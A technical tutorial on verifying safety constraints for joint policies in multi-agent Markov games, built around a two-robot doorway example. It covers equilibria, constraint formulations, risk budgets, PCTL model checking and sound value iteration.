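# Verification of constrained policies in multi-agent Markov games

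## Markov games, joint policies and safety constraints

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents acting at the same time in a shared environment. At each step, every agent picks an action, and the combined actions determine each agent's reward and, usually with some randomness, the situation they all face next. Researchers use the model for cars at an intersection, drones in shared airspace and phones competing for a radio channel. A safety constraint sets a limit on the game, such as a maximum probability of collision. Verification means establishing, by calculation or testing, whether the agents' behaviour stays within that limit.

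Checking each agent separately cannot establish that the whole system is safe, because two agents that behave acceptably alone can be dangerous together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a small example in which two agents hold different capabilities that together open up a third, forbidden capability, which neither agent can reach alone. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same conclusion about agents that couple a language model to a computer. Both papers prove that such cases exist, but neither estimates how common they are. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, name multi-agent stability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents and list multi-agent systems among the areas where research is still under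 way.

### The doorway game

A small game shows the problem. Two robots stand on opposite sides of a narrow door. At each step, each robot chooses Go or Wait without seeing the other's choice.

- If both Go, they crash with probability 0.16. Otherwise both pass.
- If only one Goes, it passes. The other passes alone at the next step, provided the task continues.
- If both Wait, they face the same choice again at the next step, provided the task continues.
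- After each step there is a 0.2 chance that the task ends there (a call-off).

Each robot's payoff is its probability of getting through. A robot that crashes is treated the same as one still waiting at the call-off, because neither has got through. The payoffs don't include damage to the door or harm to anyone standing near it. If the designers care about crashes for reasons other than the failure to get through, they have to express that as a constraint.

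The table gives the payoffs, with the left robot's first. In the last cell, V is each robot's expected payoff when it is back at the door.

| | Right robot Goes | Right robot Waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Left robot Goes** | 0.84 and 0.84 (crash probability 0.16) | 1 and 0.80 |
| **Left robot Waits** | 0.80 and 1 | 0.80 × V for each |

Either robot can Go through the door without risk when no other robot is on the other side. An engineer who tested one robot alone would record no crashes in any number of trials.

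### The model in symbols

Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, describe a **Markov game** by six ingredients:

$$\langle n,\ S,\ A,\ P,\ r,\ \gamma\rangle$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $S$ is a finite set of states, and $A = A_1\times\dots\times A_n$ is the set of joint actions, with one action per agent. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r_i(s,a)$ is agent $i$'s reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action.

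Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and many authors still call it a stochastic game. Verification papers such as He and Parker (2026), *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, call the same model a "concurrent stochastic game". *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* recalls that Shapley assumed play eventually ends with probability 1. The doorway game meets this condition because the probability that the robots are still at the door after $k$ steps is at most $0.8^k$. It needs no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), since the call-offs already make later steps less likely. A discount factor of 0.8 with no call-offs would give the same payoffs.

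The definition requires the game to be finite, which makes verification decidable when the probabilities are known. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent with unrestricted computing tools, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting the agent's memory, its running time and the size of the values it handles makes the question decidable, though answering it can still take a very large amount of computation in the worst case. Verifying a finite Markov game can also require a lot of computation, because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Two robots with two actions each have 4 joint actions, and ten such robots have 1,024.

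### Joint policies and what they induce

A **joint policy** $\pi$ gives, in each state, the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of every combination of actions. With **independent policies** each agent randomises on its own, so the joint probabilities are products:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$$

A **correlated policy** drops this restriction. The agents condition their actions on a shared random signal $\omega$, drawn with probability $q(\omega)$, such as a coin that all of them can see:

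$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{\omega}q(\omega)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid s,\omega)$$

Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, make the same distinction between "product" and "correlated" policies, and also let correlated policies depend on the whole history of play.

In the door example, suppose a fair coin decides which robot Goes first while the other Waits. The robots never crash, and each gets through with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.90. No pair of independent policies can reproduce this. For example, if each robot independently Goes half the time, both Go at once in a quarter of cases.

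Once a joint policy is in place, no choices remain, only chance. What is left is the **induced Markov chain**, a random process that moves from state to state with probabilities

$$P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The transition probabilities under a policy are the game's transition probabilities averaged over the actions that the policy may produce. When each robot independently chooses Go with probability ½, one step from the door leads to a crash (probability 0.04), both robots safely through (0.21), one robot through and the other alone at the door (0.40), the same situation again (0.20), or a call-off (0.15).

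The **value** of a joint policy for agent $i$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from a given state onward. It satisfies an equation that refers to itself, the Bellman equation:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s)}\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. When each robot tosses a private coin and chooses Go half the time, each of the four cells in the payoff table has probability ¼, so V = ¼(0.84 + 1 + 0.80 + 0.80V) = 0.66 + 0.20V, which gives V = 0.825. Each robot therefore gets less with private coins than with the shared coin, which gives 0.90.

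### Best responses and equilibria

Now hold everyone's policy still except agent $i$'s, and write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of the others. A **best response** is a policy that earns agent $i$ the most against them:

$$\pi_i^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi_i'}\ V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s)$$

The other agents are now part of the environment, so this is a single-agent Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. Against a robot that Goes half the time, the best response is to Go for certain, which earns ½ × 0.84 + ½ × 1 = 0.92.

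A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of independent policies in which everyone is already playing a best response:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s)\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'$$

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Song and colleagues require this only from the starting state, while Deng and colleagues require it from every state, which rules out equilibria that rest on threats no agent would carry out. Fink extended Shapley's existence result to games with many players and arbitrary rewards, so a finite discounted game always has at least one equilibrium of the stricter kind. Deng and colleagues show that computing even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-step game, a problem with no known efficient general method.

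The doorway game is much easier because Go is better than Wait whatever the other robot does. If the other Goes, Go earns 0.84 and Wait earns 0.80. If the other Waits, Go earns 1 and Wait earns 0.80 × V, which cannot exceed 0.80 because V is a probability. Without a constraint, the only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both robots to Go. Each gets through with probability 0.84, and they crash with probability 0.16.

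When the other robot Goes, Go is the better reply because the 0.16 risk of crashing is lower than the 0.20 risk that the task ends before a waiting robot's turn. If the crash probability were 0.25, Wait would be the better reply.

**Correlated equilibrium**, which Aumann introduced in 1974, applies the same test to correlated policies. Think of the shared signal as a recommendation to each agent. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, give the condition for a one-step game in which $\mu$ is the distribution of recommended joint actions and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff:

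$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\phi_i(a_i),a_{-i})\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(a)\big]\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \phi_i$$

The function $\phi_i$ can be any rule that maps each recommendation to the action agent $i$ takes instead, and the condition is that no such rule increases the agent's expected return. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition. In one-step games, the correlated equilibria are also the solutions of a linear program, which makes them far easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

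In a game with more than one step, it matters when the agents learn their recommendations. Anagnostides and colleagues illustrate this with a player who can either take a sure 1.25 or enter a second stage, where a fair coin picks between outcomes worth 2 and 1 to that player. Entering is worth 1.5 on average, so a player who hears the second-stage recommendation only on arrival enters. A player who sees the whole plan in advance, and learns that the coin picked the outcome worth 1, takes the 1.25 instead. The plan is therefore stable only if the player can't see it in advance, so a description of a correlated policy must specify who sees the signal and when.

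In the door example, the timing makes no difference. When the shared coin recommends Wait to one robot, that robot knows the other will Go. It earns 0.84 if it also chooses Go and 0.80 if it Waits. The shared coin is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, even though both robots do better under it than when both Go.

### Adding a constraint

The simplest constrained model has a single agent. A **constrained Markov decision process** gives it a reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep within budget:

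$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{c_j}(\pi)\le\alpha_j\quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,k$$

Here $V^{r}$ is the expected total reward, $V^{c_j}$ the expected total of the $j$-th cost, and $\alpha_j$ its budget. The agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping each expected cost within its budget. If a crash has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the expected cost is the crash probability.

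Suppose the right robot always Goes, and the left robot must keep the crash probability at or below 0.08. If the left robot Goes with probability $q$, the crash probability is $0.16q$ and its payoff is $0.80 + 0.04q$. Its best choice is $q = ½$, which gives a payoff of 0.82. Always Going exceeds the crash budget and always Waiting earns only 0.80, so the best policy has to randomise. A finite Markov decision process without budgets, by contrast, always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

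With several agents, the policies that satisfy one agent's budget depend on what the others do. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an intersection, where one car's action may or may not cause a collision, depending on what the other cars do. The same is true of the doorway. If the right robot always Waits, the left one can Go freely under any crash budget; if the right robot always Goes, a budget of 0.08 lets the left one Go only half the time. Economists studied this kind of dependence long before computer scientists did. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) traces games in which one player's permitted strategies depend on the others' strategies to Arrow and Debreu in 1954 and Rosen in 1965.

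Constrained Markov games combine the two lines of work. In *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021) trace the one-agent theory to Derman and Klein, and credit Altman and Shwartz (2000) with the first study of constrained games with any number of players and finitely many states and actions. Shimkin had already analysed zero-sum games in which only one player faces constraints, in *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints*. Much of the early motivation came from telecommunications, where an audio application, for example, should lose as little data as possible while keeping its delay under a maximum. In *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues observe that, in their class of games, an agent whose opponents have fixed their policies faces a one-agent constrained Markov decision process.

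### Two separate questions

Anyone who proposes a joint policy for a constrained game must show that it satisfies the constraint and that the agents would keep to it. A calculation on the induced Markov chain is enough to check the constraint, without considering the agents' motives. Checking whether the agents would keep to the policy requires comparing it with everything each agent could do instead. In a constrained game, this comparison leads to the idea of a constrained equilibrium, a feasible joint policy from which no agent can gain by making a feasible change to its own policy alone.

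A joint policy can be an equilibrium and still violate the safety constraint, or the reverse. When both robots Go, neither can gain by changing its action, but the policy fails every crash budget below 0.16. Under the shared coin they never crash, so the policy meets any budget, but the robot assigned to Wait can raise its chance of getting through from 0.80 to 0.84 by ignoring the coin.

How much this matters depends on who controls the robots. If one company programs both and locks the software, it may only need a proof that the robots never crash when they follow the shared coin. If the robots have different owners, or keep adjusting their behaviour to improve their own payoffs, the proof holds only while both follow the coin, and on its own it gives no reason to expect that they will.

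## Choosing what the constraint says

So far, the constraint in the doorway game has been a limit on the probability of a crash. Safety requirements can take other forms, and a policy that satisfies one form can violate another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common forms for a single agent. They differ in what they measure and in whether they tolerate rare exceptions. In the formulas below, $H$ is the last step of a run, $c(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost at step $t$, and the superscript $\pi$ means that the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$.

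### Expected total cost

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\alpha$$

This form limits only the average cost, so it allows policies that occasionally go far over budget. If a policy's runs cost 0 or 2 with equal chance, its expected cost is 1, which meets a budget of 1 even though half of its runs exceed it. That may be fine for electricity bills, where cheap days make up for expensive ones, but it is harder to defend when the cost measures injuries.

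Wachi and colleagues say the form is popular because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so many standard algorithms still apply. It also requires little memory. McMahan and Zhu (2023) note in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a single decision-maker can always act optimally with a policy that depends only on the current state and time step, though the policy may have to randomise.

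### Violation probability

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}\big[\,s_t\in U\ \text{ for some } t\le H\,\big]\le\delta$$

Here $U$ is the set of unsafe states, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable share of runs that ever enter it. In the doorway game, where a crash can happen only once per run, this constraint is the same as a limit on expected cost.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that limiting the probability of a violation is not, in general, equivalent to limiting the expected number of unsafe steps. Suppose a drone enters a no-fly zone in 1% of its flights and stays there for 20 steps each time. Its violation probability is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 on the expected number guarantees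 a violation probability of at most 0.05. However, that budget also rejects this drone, whose violation probability is already below 0.05.

A limit on the probability of violation allows violations of any severity, provided they are rare enough. It also allows a policy to include deliberate violations that reduce cost. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give an example in which doing nothing has zero cost but is always unsafe, while making an effort has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the run has to be safe with probability at least 0.25, the minimum-cost policy makes the effort only half the time. They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely in 60% of runs. The standard method saved energy by sometimes abandoning the delivery. When they minimised only the cost of successful runs, the average cost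 of those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

Agents can obey this constraint without memory by acting cautiously in every state, but the optimal policy may need one bit of memory. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) use that bit in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* to record whether the run has already been unsafe. After a violation, caution no longer helps to meet the constraint, so the optimal action in a given state can change. The doorway robots don't need the bit because the crash state already records the crash.

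### A limit at every visited state

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}\big[\,g(s_t)\le\ell\ \text{ for every } t\le H\,\big]=1$$

The function $g$ measures something in each state, such as speed, and $\ell$ is its limit. This form rules out any possible breach, however brief or unlikely. In the doorway game, it forbids any chance of a crash, so independent robots can satisfy it only if at least one of them is certain to Wait whenever both are at the door. It does not limit the harm that accumulates over many steps, so a machine allowed to release 1 unit of smoke per step can release 100 units in 100 steps.

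The agents don't need to remember earlier states, but they do have to look ahead. A car speeding towards a wall may still be within every limit but already unable to stop in time. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) therefore requires the agents to stay inside a "controlled invariant set", a set of states from which they can remain within the limit indefinitely.

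### Anytime constraints

An **anytime constraint** requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every step of every possible run. McMahan and Zhu studied it for one agent, and McMahan (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, extended it to Markov games, with a budget $\alpha_i$ for each agent $i$:

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k}c_i(s_t,a_t)\le\alpha_i\ \text{ for every } k\le H \text{ and every agent } i\Big]=1$$

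The running total matters when costs can be negative, as when refuelling offsets fuel consumption. A car that starts with 50 litres can't burn 60 and then take on 20, even though its net consumption would be only 40. If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so checking the final total of every run is enough.

Policies that meet an expected budget can break an anytime constraint by any amount, a result that McMahan carries over from the work with Zhu. Suppose an action costs $M$ with probability $1/M$ and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is 1 whatever $M$ is, so it meets an expected budget of 1 even when $M$ = 1,000,000 and one run in a million costs a million. If $M$ is at least 1,000, the action also meets a violation limit of 0.1%.

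To make good use of an anytime budget, agents have to remember their accumulated cost. In an example from McMahan and Zhu, here with a budget of 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can either take a reward at a cost of 1 or do nothing. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward whenever that cost was 0, which is half the time, but an agent that doesn't remember it can never take the reward without risking going over budget. If the budget of 1 applied only to expected cost, the agent without memory could also take the reward half the time, but a quarter of its runs would cost 2.

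In a game, the agents may also have to track one another's totals and coordinate their choices. McMahan notes that feasible joint policies are generally neither memoryless nor independent, and proves that even deciding whether a feasible joint policy exists is NP-hard. This hardness also limits how fast anyone can compute equilibria under these constraints.

Small errors in an anytime budget can matter a lot. If the only rewarding action costs exactly 1, an agent with a budget of 0.999 can never take it. If the same budget limited only the expected cost, the agent could take the action with probability 0.999 and lose almost no expected reward.

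The table compares five policies under a budget of 1. For the violation probability, a run counts as unsafe if its final total exceeds 1, and at most 1% of runs may be unsafe.

| Costs under the policy | Expected total at most 1 | Final total above 1 in at most 1% of runs | No step costs more than 1 | Running total never above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, once in every run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
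| 0 or 2 with equal chance, in one step | Yes | No (50%) | No | No |
| 1,000 with probability 0.001, in one step | Yes | Yes (0.1%) | No | No |
| 0.1 at each of 20 steps | No (2) | No (100%) | Yes | No |
| 1, then 1, then −1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (reaches 2) |

### Temporal-logic safety formulas

Some requirements concern the order of events. Linear temporal logic expresses them by combining facts about states, such as "crashed", with operators such as "always" and "until". Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the part of this logic that expresses safety, and require a formula $\varphi$ to hold in every run:

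$$\rho\models\varphi\qquad\text{for every run } \rho \text{ that } \pi \text{ can produce}$$

The formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{crashed}$ means "the robots never crash", and $\neg\text{through}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{flash}$ means "no robot is through the door until a warning light has flashed". Because $\mathsf{W}$ is "weak until", the second formula also holds on runs in which the light never flashes and no robot ever gets through.

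A safety formula rules out every run with a "bad prefix", a beginning that violates the formula no matter what happens later. Agents that achieve nothing can still satisfy such a formula. For example, two robots that Wait forever satisfy both formulas. A safety formula can't require them to get through eventually, because after any finite wait they still might get through later.

The memory needed depends on the formula. The first requires only the current state. For the second, the agents need one bit to record the flash, since the light may be off again when they reach the door. In general, a small automaton called a monitor reads the events and enters a bad state as soon as a bad prefix has occurred. Designers can also use the monitor to block unsafe actions at run time.

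### Individual and shared constraints

An individual constraint belongs to one agent, while a shared constraint binds the whole team. With expected costs, the two look like this:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\alpha_i\quad\text{(agent } i\text{)}\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\alpha\quad\text{(team)}$$

A limit on one robot's battery use is an individual constraint, even if the robot uses more power when others block its way. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives an example of a shared constraint, in which several robots carry one payload that must not hit an obstacle. If it does, the team's cost isn't enough to identify which robot should have moved differently.

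Collision avoidance is a shared constraint because neither agent's action is unsafe by itself. Adalat and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. If the designers replace the shared constraint with separate rules that allow an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does, each agent can choose only 0. In the doorway game, such rules would make both robots Wait until the call-off, so neither would get through. To do better, they need some form of commitment, such as a promise by one robot to Wait while the other Goes.

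### Splitting a team budget

A team of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and limiting each pair's risk is often easier than limiting the team's risk directly. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, connects the two:

$$\Pr[\text{some pair collides}]\ \le\ \sum_{i<j}\Pr[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}\,]$$

Designers can therefore give each pair its own budget, as long as the pair budgets add up to no more than the team budget. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) applies the same rule to divide a joint risk among individual constraints. In *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) instead start with a bound $\rho$ on each pair's risk and conclude that the whole team avoids collisions with probability at least $1-\tfrac{n(n-1)}{2}\rho$.

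Ten robots form 45 pairs, so splitting a team budget of 0.09 equally allows each pair a collision probability of 0.002. Each pair's probability must be computed in the full game with all ten robots, because a robot that swerves to avoid one neighbour may hit another.

The bound holds whether or not the collisions are independent, but it can make the team more cautious than necessary. If the 45 collision events were independent and each had probability 0.002, the chance of at least one would be 0.086, close to the budget. If one faulty beacon caused all of them in the same runs, the chance would be only 0.002, and the split would be 45 times stricter than the budget requires. When the pair risks are larger, the bound can become useless. For example, 45 pairs at 0.03 each give a bound of 1.35, but a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway.

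Equal shares can waste more of the budget, because two robots that never meet get the same allowance as two that meet every minute. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that equal shares are the usual choice because optimising the shares typically makes the problem intractable, and that the method tends to be conservative even with the best shares. Splitting the budget over time makes the shares even smaller. With 100 steps, the ten robots need 4,500 shares of 0.00002 each.

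### What to write down before checking

Whether a policy meets a constraint also depends on choices that the constraint's name leaves open, such as whether the limit applies to the average over starting states or to each one. Suppose a task has 100 equally likely starting states, and a policy always crashes from one of them and never from the others. Its average violation probability is 0.01, so it meets a limit of 0.01 on the average. It does not meet the same limit applied to each state, because its violation probability from the one bad state is 1.

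The risk of a violation also depends on the horizon. When two robots both choose Go, they crash with probability 0.16 on one trip, but over ten independent trips the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.82. Schmid and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that if a task never ends, the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions. Engineers therefore often limit the risk at each step instead, but a small risk per step can still produce a large risk overall. For example, a 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps gives a 63% risk of at least one violation during the run.

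Discounting can hide a late violation. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a crash certain to happen at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. The policy meets a discounted budget of 0.01 even though every run ends in a crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that when a violation can happen only once, the discounted figure is the probability that it occurs before a random cut-off, which has a $1-\gamma$ chance of coming after each step. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the cut-off comes after 100 steps on average. The call-offs in the doorway game are a real cut-off of this kind, but in a task that carries on, discounting gives later harm too little weight. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up their safety cost without discounting, so the worst violation counts in full whenever it occurs.

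The designers also have to record what each agent observes. For example, the doorway robots never crash with a shared coin, but they crash with probability 0.05 with private coins. *Stochastic Generalized Dynamic Games with Coupled Chance Constraints* (Yadollahi, Kebriaei and Soudjani, 2025) studies games in which the players fix all their actions at the start and can't react to what they see later. A guarantee for such players doesn't automatically cover players who react.

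Finally, the guarantee must specify which agents are assumed to follow their policies. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues contrast cooperative agents, which can share the work of avoiding a collision, with the opposite extreme, where an agent must assume the others are trying to hit it. Under the shared coin, the crash probability rises from 0 to 0.08 if the right robot ignores the coin and always Goes. A complete constraint for the game could read: "Starting with both robots at the door, the probability of a crash before the task ends is at most 0.05, without discounting, provided that both robots see the coin and follow it." The shared coin meets this constraint, but it would not if the limit also had to hold when one robot ignores the coin.

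## Checking a fixed joint policy exactly

In a finite game with known probabilities, a computer can calculate the violation probability of a fixed joint policy without simulating any runs. The procedure has five steps.

1. Combine the agents' policies into the induced Markov chain.
2. Mark the unsafe states and give each one a violation probability of 1.
3. Find the states that have no path to an unsafe state, and give each one a violation probability of 0. A search backwards from the unsafe states finds them, since they are the states it never reaches.
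4. Solve one linear equation for each remaining state: $$x(s)=\sum_{s'}P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)\,x(s')$$
5. Compare the value at the starting state with the budget.

When each doorway robot Goes with probability ½, one step leads to a crash with probability 0.04 and leaves both robots at the door with probability 0.20. After any other outcome, a crash is no longer possible. The probability x of an eventual crash therefore satisfies x = 0.04 + 0.2x, which gives x = 0.05, so the policy exactly meets a 5% budget.

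Without step 3, the equations can have wrong solutions. After a call-off the chain stays in the same state forever, so the equation for that state is x = x, which any number satisfies. A solver that set x to 1 would report a crash probability of 0.2375 at the door. Quatmann and Katoen (2018) note in *Sound Value Iteration* that the system has a unique solution once the states with probability 0 are removed.

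For an expected cost, each equation also adds the cost of the current step, as the Bellman equation adds the current reward. If every step of the doorway game costs one unit of energy, the expected cost y satisfies y = 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2y, where the term 0.4 × 1 accounts for the one more step that a robot left alone at the door needs. The solution is y = 1.75 units. The solver must first check that the run ends with probability 1, since otherwise the expected cost may be infinite.

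Solving the equations can also reveal a risk that is not apparent from a single step. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes two robots that cross a three-cell corridor in opposite directions. If both try to enter the middle cell, they crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise stay put. If both keep trying, the probability x that they eventually crash satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.9x, so x = 1.

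### Writing the requirement in PCTL

A model checker needs the requirement in a formal language. PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers for probabilistic systems, accept probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. In PCTL, the 5% crash limit is:

$$\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.05}\,[\,\mathsf{F}\ \text{crashed}\,]$$

$\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually", so the formula requires the probability of ever reaching a crashed state to be at most 0.05. $\mathsf{F}^{\le 10}$ would count only crashes in the first ten steps. $\mathsf{U}$, "until", can combine safety with progress. For example, $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.75}\,[\,\neg\text{crashed}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{both through}\,]$ requires both robots to get through without a crash with probability at least 0.75. The half-and-half policy satisfies this formula because the probability is 0.7625 under that policy.

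Designers can write a separate formula for each agent. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) uses a game in which three robots collect flags while cameras try to catch them. One robot must have a capture probability below 0.15, while the limit for each of the other two is 0.3. A stricter limit for one robot makes sense when it is more valuable than the others.

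Strictly, a PCTL formula is either true or false, but engineers usually want the probability itself, because policies with probabilities of 0.049 and 0.001 both pass a 5% limit. Storm can return that probability, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) calls a request for it a "PCTL query".

### Requirements about the order of events

To check a requirement about the order of events, the model checker runs a monitor, the small automaton from the previous section, alongside the chain. Each state of the combined chain is a pair of a game state and a monitor state. The unsafe states are the pairs in which the monitor has entered its bad state, and the model checker then follows the same five steps as before.

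Under the earlier rule, no robot may get through the door until a warning light has flashed. Suppose the light flashes with probability ½ just before each step, and the robots ignore it. If the light has not flashed, at least one robot gets through in that step with probability 0.71, which breaks the rule, and both are still at the door with probability 0.20. The probability x that the robots break the rule therefore satisfies x = ½ × 0.71 + ½ × 0.2x, so they break it in about 39% of runs.

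The monitor for this rule has three states (no flash yet, flash seen, rule broken), so it makes the chain at most three times larger. Other formulas need much larger automata. A requirement such as "the robots return to their charger again and again" needs a different type of automaton, because no finite run can violate it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that checking a Markov decision process against such formulas takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula but polynomial in the size of the model.

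### When the calculation stops too soon

Solving the equations exactly is slow for large chains because the arithmetic in Gaussian elimination, the standard exact method, grows with the cube of the number of states (*Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, 2022). Most tools in verification competitions instead use variants of value iteration, according to *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026).

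Value iteration starts with a guess and repeatedly puts the current guess into the right-hand side of the equations to get the next one. For the doorway game, starting from 0, it gives 0.04, 0.048, 0.0496 and 0.04992. These numbers approach 0.05 but never reach it, because the nth number is the exact probability of a crash within n steps and leaves out later crashes.

Suppose the budget is 0.0499 and the program stops when an update changes the result by less than 0.002. It stops at 0.0496 and passes the policy, although the true probability of 0.05 is over budget. Estimates from below are risky for a limit on crashes because they make the policy look safer than it is. For a minimum probability of reaching a goal, the same error is cautious.

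The error in the doorway game is small because most runs are decided quickly. If a chain has one undecided state and stays there with probability $p$ at each step, the remaining error is $p/(1-p)$ times the last change. In the doorway game, $p$ = 0.2, so the error is a quarter of the last change. With $p$ = 0.9999, the error would be 9,999 times the last change, so a program that stops when the change falls below one millionth can still be wrong by about 0.01.

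Real tools have made larger errors. Quatmann and Katoen gave PRISM and Storm a small model in which the correct probability was 0.75. With the precision set to one millionth, both returned 0.7248, which is off by about 25,000 times that amount. Baier, Klein and colleagues warn in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that such results can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### Bounds from both sides

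Interval iteration solves this problem by running the same updates from two starting points. One sequence starts at 0 and stays below the true probability, and the other starts at 1 and stays above it.

| Updates | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.0496 | 0.0576 |
| 4 | 0.04992 | 0.05152 |
| 5 | 0.049984 | 0.050304 |

A policy passes when the upper bound is within the budget and fails when the lower bound exceeds it. With a budget of 0.0499, the result is still undecided after the third update, but the fourth shows that the policy fails. Unlike probabilities, which never exceed 1, expected costs have no general upper limit, so Baier and colleagues calculate a safe starting upper bound from a bound on how often the run visits each state.

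Interval iteration can be slow, and needed about 300,000 iterations on a small model of Quatmann and Katoen's. Their own method uses the runs already decided to bound the outcomes of the rest. In the doorway game, 80% of runs are decided after one step, and 5% of those end in a crash. The undecided runs are back at the door, where they face the same odds, so the total crash probability is 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05. With several undecided states, the method calculates the share of decided runs that crash from each state, and uses the lowest and highest shares as bounds. It was about 20% faster on average in their tests.

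Interval iteration can't decide whether the policy meets a budget of exactly 0.05, because the upper bound never quite comes down to 0.05 and the lower bound never exceeds it. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, prove a result that can settle such cases: a proposed set of values is a valid upper bound if one update doesn't raise any of them. For the doorway game, the proposal is 1/20, and the update gives 1/25 + 1/5 × 1/20 = 1/20. The crash probability is therefore at most 5%.

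Anyone can check this certificate without trusting the program that produced it. This matters because model checkers can contain bugs, use unsound algorithms or rely on faulty outside software. They can also make rounding errors, since computers usually store a number such as 0.05 only approximately. Chatterjee and colleagues built a certificate checker and proved it correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) addresses the rounding problem with a verified version of interval iteration.

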